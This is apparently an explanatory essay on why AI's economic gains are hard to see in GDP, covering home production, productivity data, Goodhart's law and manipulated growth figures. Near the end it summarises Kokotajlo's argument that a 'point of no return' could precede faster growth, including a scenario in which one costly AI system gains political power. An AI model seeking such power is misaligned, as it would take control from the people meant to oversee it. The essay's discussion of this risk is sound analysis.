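The ratio to GDP is only a rough guide, because GDP leaves out the consumer surplus from everything else people buy. The answers to the hypothetical survey questions also include some value that GDP already counts, where people use AI for work, and they miss most of the future value of programs people have already built.

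### How much spending would have to move home

Another way to judge the size of the omission is to ask how much people would have to stop buying before GDP growth changed noticeably. Suppose households cancel software subscriptions and stop paying for tax preparation, tutoring and legal advice because they can do the work themselves with AI. Taking 0.1 percentage points off a year's growth would require a fall in spending of about $32 billion:

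share that must move home = $32 billion ÷ yearly spending on these services

The table uses assumed totals for household spending on the four services, all bought from American companies. Prices stay the same, and households save the money instead of spending it on something else.

| Assumed yearly spending on the four services | Relative to GDP | Share that must move home in one year |
|---|---|---|
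| $200 billion | 0.6% | 16% |
| $400 billion | 1.3% | 8% |
| $600 billion | 1.9% | 5% |

If spending were $400 billion, 8 percent of it, or $32 billion, would have to shift from purchases to home production within a year. That equals about 267 million cancelled subscriptions to the $120 budgeting app, or more than two for each of the 123 million American households that Syverson counted in 2015.

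Many of these services would be hard to replace. People can draft a simple will with a chatbot, but they may still want a lawyer in court. If AI could replace only a quarter of the $400 billion, households would have to start doing nearly a third of that $100 billion of work for themselves in one year.

As with the budgeting app, GDP would fall by less if households spent some of what they saved. If they spent half of it on other American products, GDP would fall by $32 billion only if they replaced $64 billion of purchased services with home-made ones. Home-made services worth $32 billion at the old prices would equal 0.1 percent of GDP whatever households did with their savings.

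A single move would lower growth only once. The next year, GDP would grow at its usual rate from a slightly lower level. To take 0.1 percentage points off growth every year, households would have to move about another $32 billion of spending each year. At that pace, the whole $400 billion would be gone in a little over 12 years.

The scenario leaves out programs like the medicine tracker, which replace nothing people used to buy. Even a very large number of them wouldn't show up as lost spending.

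### Other reasons AI is hard to see in GDP

Home production is only one possible reason why AI has had less visible effect on GDP than its capabilities might suggest. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, discuss two others. National accounts scatter AI activity across industries such as cloud computing, software and professional services. And AI improves so quickly that ordinary price indexes may not keep up. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, but wrote the paper in other roles.)

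One method treats the AI sector as an island that trades with the rest of the economy. It starts with an estimate of the electricity that American AI data centers use, converts this into the hours of chip time it supports, and multiplies those hours by rental prices. It then adds a mark-up for AI services and subtracts the cost of the electricity and labor that the island "imports". The resulting "AI GDP" was about $250 billion in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024.

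To adjust for quality, they track the price of the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance. The price per token fell about 97 percent a year, but answers became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of AI output fell about 94 percent a year. With this adjustment, and a smaller one for training, real AI GDP grew around 2,600 percent in both 2024 and 2025.

Ordinary GDP didn't necessarily miss a boom of the same size. Much of AI's output is an intermediate input, and if a chatbot's answers cost a sixteenth as much, a plumbing company that uses it doesn't repair 16 times as many pipes. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed directly into final output. They call this an upper bound and don't claim that the error is large enough today to change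 the headline figures much. They expect it to matter more if AI starts to replace human labor on a large scale, because AI would then depend less on people to use it than earlier digital technologies did.

AI GDP starts from computing power instead of sales, so it includes free chatbot use. But it measures the chatbot's answers, not what people make with them, so it would leave out the finished budgeting app, just as GDP does.

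Time saved at work is a different kind of gain, and it may not show up in output. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026), economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the past week said it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8 percent, which amounts to 1.4 percent across the whole workforce. But workers who saved more time didn't report larger increases in output (the correlation was 0.008).

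Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job. If someone finishes a report an hour early and spends the hour chatting with colleagues, neither output nor paid hours change, so measured productivity stays the same. If the whole workforce had turned its time savings into output, productivity would have been about 1.4 percent higher, a much larger effect than in the spending scenario above. However, workers estimated their own time savings and output. A correlation near zero also doesn't rule out a rise in average output, since AI could have helped workers produce more whether or not it saved them time.

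Delay is a simpler explanation, since businesses may need time to reorganize before AI has much effect on output. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), cite a Census Bureau survey in which about 17 percent of American firms used AI in March 2026. In a Gallup survey from late 2025, half of workers had used AI at work, but only 13 percent used it daily. Baily and colleagues expect generative AI to raise productivity growth, but they describe its effect so far as uncertain.

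If the cause is delay, the gains should eventually appear in GDP without any change to the accounts. Better price indexes could capture more of the quality improvements. But what households make for themselves would still be missing, because GDP excludes it by rule.

### The latest productivity figures

American productivity has grown faster recently than it did in the decade after 2005. Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, so the change over a full year is a better guide. That change was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Productivity grew 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015 and 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004.

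Economists disagree about what such figures show about AI. In May 2026, Korinek and McKelvey wrote that productivity statistics had "barely ticked up" and that the clearest sign of AI in the economic data was investment in data centers. They think delay and measurement problems are both part of the reason. Baily and colleagues put more weight on how long a new technology takes to spread. Suh and Oh's survey suggests that some gains may never reach the statistics unless employers reorganize work.

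The timing of productivity growth gives little support to the idea that AI has already sped it up much. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put average productivity growth in the current business cycle at 2.2 percent a year. That cycle began in late 2019, about three years before ChatGPT came out, and growth over the latest year was no faster than the average. AI could still have contributed, since growth might have slowed without it.

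The productivity growth figures are too imprecise to show whether people are making more for themselves. In March, the bureau raised its estimate of productivity growth over the business cycle by 0.2 percentage points, mainly because it had revised hours worked downward. That increase was twice as large as the effect of households replacing $32 billion of purchases in one year with things they make themselves.

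## Goodhart's law and GDP as a gauge of technology

What households make for themselves may be too small to make GDP a misleading measure of economic growth. Leaving it out could matter more when a government tries to raise GDP, or when people use growth to judge what a technology can do. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target, explains only part of the problem.

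### Where the law comes from

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 about Britain's attempts to manage its money supply. The money supply and spending had tended to move together, so controlling one seemed like a way to control the other. Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). For example, if a central bank limits ordinary bank deposits, people can move their money into accounts that the target doesn't cover. The official measure of money then falls, while spending stays about the same.

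*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) credits the American psychologist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem first. Campbell argued that the more people rely on any number to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track. For example, a school judged mainly by its test scores may stop teaching whatever isn't on the test.

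The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is catchier than the original and probably too strong, since a measure can lose some of its value and still be useful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which raising the measure further stops helping the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ greatly. If very large gaps occur occasionally, someone seeking the highest score is likely to choose an option that has one.

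### Wrong from the start, or spoiled by use

A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms low is wrong by the same amount every morning, but if the person standing on it leans on the sink to lower the reading, the error also depends on how much they want to lose weight.

GDP excludes home production, which makes it like the badly set scale. This exclusion is older than modern GDP, and it leaves out a home-made budgeting app whether or not the government has a growth target, so it isn't strictly a case of Goodhart's law.

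People who know that GDP leaves out unpaid household work can raise measured growth by moving some of that work into the market. Coyle observes that almost all policy debate treats GDP as an indicator of economic welfare, so there is a temptation to do this.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways a measure can diverge from a goal when it is optimized, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They had AI systems in mind as well as public policy. None of their examples involves GDP, but each has a fairly close GDP counterpart.

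### Choosing by an imperfect measure

The regressional variant needs no cheating and no change in the economy. It arises whenever a measure equals the goal plus some error:

GDP = welfare + everything else that moves GDP

Suppose a finance ministry compares hundreds of possible policies. Their true effects on welfare follow a bell curve around zero, and the errors in GDP follow an equally wide one. A policy that appears to raise GDP by 2 percent will, on average, raise welfare by the equivalent of 1 percent, because choosing policies for their high GDP figures also favors those whose errors inflate the figure. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

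The gap between GDP and welfare is well documented. Coyle cites a study by Jones and Klenow that compared rich countries by GDP per person and then by a broader measure that also covers leisure, mortality and inequality. The United States has a large lead in GDP per person but almost none on the broader measure. Unlike the error in the simple formula, this gap isn't random. A government that chose to copy the richest large economy by GDP could also copy its working hours.

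### When households can do skilled work

In the extremal variant, people learn how a measure relates to a goal under ordinary conditions, but the relationship fails under unusual ones. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.

For most of the twentieth century, few people could do an accountant's or a programmer's work themselves. Better techniques for such work mostly reached households through the professionals they paid, so GDP could register them. AI can now bring the same improvements directly to households. Suppose a household pays a tax preparer $250. In one case, a new tool halves the preparer's costs and the fee falls to $125. In the other, a free chatbot lets the household do an equally good return in five hours, and it values its time at $25 an hour. In both cases, the household spends the money it saves, and anyone whose work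 is no longer needed finds another job.

| | Preparer gets the tool | Household gets the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to the preparer | $125 | $0 |
| Spent on other things | $125 | $250 |
| Value of the household's own time | $0 | $125 |
| Household's gain | $125 | $125 |
| Change in real GDP | +$125 | $0 |

The household gains $125 either way, but real GDP rises only when the preparer gets the tool, because the price index reflects the lower fee and the household buys $125 more of other things.

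The claim that this has already weakened the link between GDP and living standards is conjecture. BEA's estimates show American household production shrinking relative to GDP since 2003, although they could miss work that people finish faster. The case also stretches Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, which concerns pressure that pushes a system into unfamiliar conditions. Here a new technology causes the change, and nobody has to be aiming at GDP.

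### Moving work into the market

In the causal variant, people change the measure's relationship to the goal by acting on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything more.

Policies that move unpaid work into paid jobs have a similar effect, though they usually bring a real benefit. Suppose a childcare subsidy persuades a parent to take a job that adds $40,000 a year to output, and a previously unemployed childminder now looks after the child for $25,000. GDP rises by $65,000. But the parent used to provide that care unpaid, and if it was also worth $25,000, total output including unpaid work has risen by only $40,000. The subsidy may well be worthwhile, but a minister who judged it by GDP would overstate the gain by more than 60 percent.

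When American women moved into paid work after 1965, GDP grew slightly faster than a total that included housework. This supports the accounting part of the argument, but it doesn't show that any government encouraged the change to improve its growth figures. Women had their own reasons for taking paid work, and governments had their own reasons for passing equal-pay laws.

With AI, a government could also pursue the same policy in reverse, by stopping work from moving into the home. It could, for example, require a licensed professional to prepare every tax return. If a million households that now prepare their own returns each paid a professional $250 out of savings, GDP would rise by $250 million, but the country would have no more tax returns than before. This is also conjecture. Such a rule would more likely come from tax preparers protecting their fees than from a finance ministry seeking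 growth, but official growth figures would not show it as a loss.

### Growth figures and night-time lights

Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant involves someone with their own goals. Their best-known example is a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A government that publishes its own growth figures is in a similar position to the breeders, because citizens, investors and lenders judge it partly by those figures.

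The best evidence comes from *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022), which compares countries' reported GDP with the light that satellites record at night. Places tend to get brighter as their economies grow, and statistical offices can't alter the satellite readings. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute.

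Martinez doesn't simply look for countries whose GDP grew faster than their lights, since there could be many innocent reasons for that. An earlier version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2017), explains the design. It allows every country its own normal level of light and every year its own worldwide shift, and then estimates

% change in reported GDP = (*a* + *b* × autocracy) × % change in light

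Here *a* is the usual relationship between light and GDP in a fully democratic country, and *b* measures how much steeper that relationship gets as a country becomes more autocratic. If nobody manipulates the figures, *b* should be zero. Suppose 10 percent more light goes with 3 percent more GDP in democracies but 4 percent more in autocracies. Then something has added a percentage point to GDP growth in the autocracies.

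Martinez concludes that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 2 percent is reported as 2.7 percent. Over 21 years, an economy that grew 52 percent would appear to have grown 75 percent. Correcting for this raises the number of democracies among the world's 20 fastest-growing economies from 5 to 10, Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy (2022).

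The details of the gap suggest deliberate exaggeration. In the earlier version, the gap widens in years of weak growth and in the year before an election. Among poor countries that had been receiving subsidized loans and grants, it appears only after their income passes the limit for that aid, when they no longer benefit from looking poor. It appears in investment and government spending, which depend on the government's own records, but not in exports and imports, which trading partners also record, or in household consumption, which surveys can check. It also does not appear in countries that have signed up to the International Monetary Fund's stricter standard for publishing data.

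Night-time light is a rough measure, however. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) found that the relationship between light and GDP varies with the size of the area, the period and the satellite. In the United States, light has been falling while GDP grows. The satellites generally pass over at around 1:30 or 3 in the morning, well after most people have stopped spending. Gibson and colleagues also reran the data from the study whose design Martinez followed. After they controlled for year-to-year changes common to all countries, lights explained 21 percent of the variation in countries' GDP over time, down from 77 percent.

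Noise in the measure makes the 35 percent figure less certain, but it wouldn't by itself produce a gap that grows before elections and disappears where outsiders can check. A systematic difference between regimes is a more serious worry. For example, an autocracy that really did direct its growth into public works might show part of the same pattern. Martinez found that differences in the make-up of GDP, urbanization and access to electricity did not explain the result. The earlier version, with data only to 2008, put the exaggeration at 15 to 30 percent in the most authoritarian countries, so the existence of the exaggeration is more certain than its size.

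Democracies face the same temptation. Martinez cites studies of European governments that used creative accounting to get around the EU's budget rules. The night-light result documents how people distort a figure when their jobs depend on it. It gives no reason to think that American or British growth figures are false, and it has nothing to do with home production.

### Ten percent growth as a test for AI

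AI companies usually measure their progress with benchmarks, sets of test questions or tasks. In Patel's *Satya Nadella*, a podcast interview from February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive dismissed companies' claims to have reached artificial general intelligence as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Nadella proposed a different test: "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%."

People often repeat Nadella's 10 percent growth target without the sentence shortly before it, in which he spoke of "10%, 7%, developed world, inflation-adjusted, growing at 5%". An economy doubles in just over seven years at 10 percent annual growth, but takes about fourteen at 5 percent. Nadella also put the developed world's growth at 2 percent, or perhaps zero after inflation, but the 2 percent that people usually quote for rich countries is already adjusted for inflation.

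World GDP growth is a good test against hype because a company can't train a model to do well on it the way it can with a benchmark. If rich countries started growing 5 percent a year and kept it up, it would be hard to deny that something had changed. Slower growth would be much weaker evidence that nothing had, because GDP can miss gains or register them late.

Home production is unlikely to be hiding a boom on Nadella's scale. Suppose American GDP grows 3 percent. Household production makes up about 16 percent of the official total that includes it, so it would have to grow 15.5 percent in a year to bring that total's growth up to 5 percent:

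(0.84 × 3%) + (0.16 × 15.5%) ≈ 5%

That would be about $870 billion of extra household output. The latest yearly increase in consumer surplus, estimated from the surveys of AI users, is $67 billion. Even allowing for what those surveys miss, only a very large error could explain the difference.

Timing is a bigger problem. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020) objected to defining AI milestones by economic growth, a common practice among people who study AI risk. Under one such definition, AI is "transformative" if it makes the world economy grow ten times as fast. Under another, AI's arrival is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

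Kokotajlo argues that faster growth would be an effect of more capable AI, and would take time because companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established rivals. He compares predicting AI from GDP to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperatures. He argues that people should want to predict the date of the "point of no return", when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risks from AI, which could come years before growth picks up. In one of the essay's scenarios, an AI system costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. That is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a single copy might be enough to gain political power.

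The essay uses European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the world's oceans, yet world economic growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Someone watching only world GDP would have missed one of the largest shifts of power in history.

Kokotajlo says only that the point of no return could plausibly come first, and warns against relying heavily on the analogy. The slow spread of AI among firms supports the claim about delay reasonably well. The point of no return is conjecture, and it may be impossible to test in time for the result to be useful.

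### What GDP has in its favor

GDP is hard for a single company to manipulate. Suppose two AI companies each buy $1 billion of services from the other. Their combined sales rise by $2 billion, but GDP doesn't change, because each purchase is an intermediate input. This matters for AI because large technology companies have been investing in their own suppliers and customers, which the analyst Gil Luria calls "circular activity" (Roytburg 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). If each company recorded its purchase as an investment, GDP would rise, but only by $2 billion, or about 0.006 percent of American GDP.

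GDP is easier to distort in small countries. Ireland's reported GDP jumped by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because a few multinationals had moved intellectual property there. They seem to have done this for tax reasons, and the jump in GDP was a side effect.

Most countries have also compiled GDP under broadly the same rules for decades. Johnston (2024), in *Beyond GDP*, counts the continuity of staff and methods as one of the main advantages of official statistics. A new measure would have no track record, so nobody could tell whether this year's figure was unusual.

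GDP also tracks things that governments have to manage. It consists largely of wages, profits and purchases, which governments tax. A home-made budgeting app doesn't generate a salary or pension contributions for anyone. Hill wanted to keep a market measure for much the same reason, even while proposing a broader one.

GDP still isn't a good measure of what AI does for people at home, but any replacement would have to remain accurate once companies and governments had a reason to influence it.

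### Would other measures hold up better?

In 2026, several large technology firms ranked employees by how many tokens, or chunks of text, they ran through AI models. Running up a high count became known as "tokenmaxxing". Amazon employees reportedly used the company's AI tool for trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard, according to Roytburg, who cites the *Financial Times*. Amazon had told them that the counts wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several didn't believe it.

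At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that covered about 85,000 workers and recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million each. It came down two days after the news broke, according to Fortune (2026), though the notice on the page gave leaked data as the reason and didn't mention gaming of the leaderboard. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) reports that by August, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Uber had all dropped or cut back their leaderboards. In LeadDev's survey, 57 percent of respondents thought tokenmaxxing didn't measure real value.

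The evidence of gaming comes from what employees told journalists, but it fits the incentive, since a token count rises when a model does more work, whether or not anyone needed it. Luria defends such incentives on the grounds that most people won't try a new tool without one, and a crude count may be good enough for that. But token counts would make a poor national statistic, because a company could raise its score by making its chatbot more long-winded.

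Governments don't yet use surveys of consumer surplus, like those behind GDP-B, as targets, so how targeting would affect them is conjecture. They look safer because nobody publishes rankings based on them. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, consider a similar case, a national happiness index. They argue that once a government makes the index its goal, citizens have a reason to answer strategically and the government has a reason to manipulate the result.

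Users could easily skew the AI survey this way because it asks about imaginary payments. They might do so if they believed a high total would protect their chatbots from regulation. If 5 percent of users would really give up AI for a month for $1 but said they would refuse even $500, the average would rise by about $25 a month and the national total by about $35 billion, or a fifth of the March estimate. If the survey paid people real money to stop using AI, those who exaggerated would miss out on payments they would rather take, but the survey would be much more expensive.

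Companies could also raise measured surplus without anyone lying. Someone who has finished building a budgeting app with a chatbot might accept $1 a month to give up the chatbot. If the chatbot's owner changed the product so that the app worked only inside it, that person would want at least another $10 a month to cover a subscription to a replacement app. Measured surplus would rise because the user was locked in. This would be the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which pursuing a measure does harm.

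A household satellite account based on hours has a different weakness, because a government can raise the total by getting people to spend longer on their chores.

Johnston recommends putting a measure of household income beside GDP. The 2025 SNA includes one that adds the value of free public services, such as health care and education, to households' after-tax income. Unlike GDP, this measure doesn't fall when a person cancels a $120 subscription, but it also doesn't rise when they build the replacement. In most countries the same office would publish both figures, so a government willing to falsify one could falsify the other.
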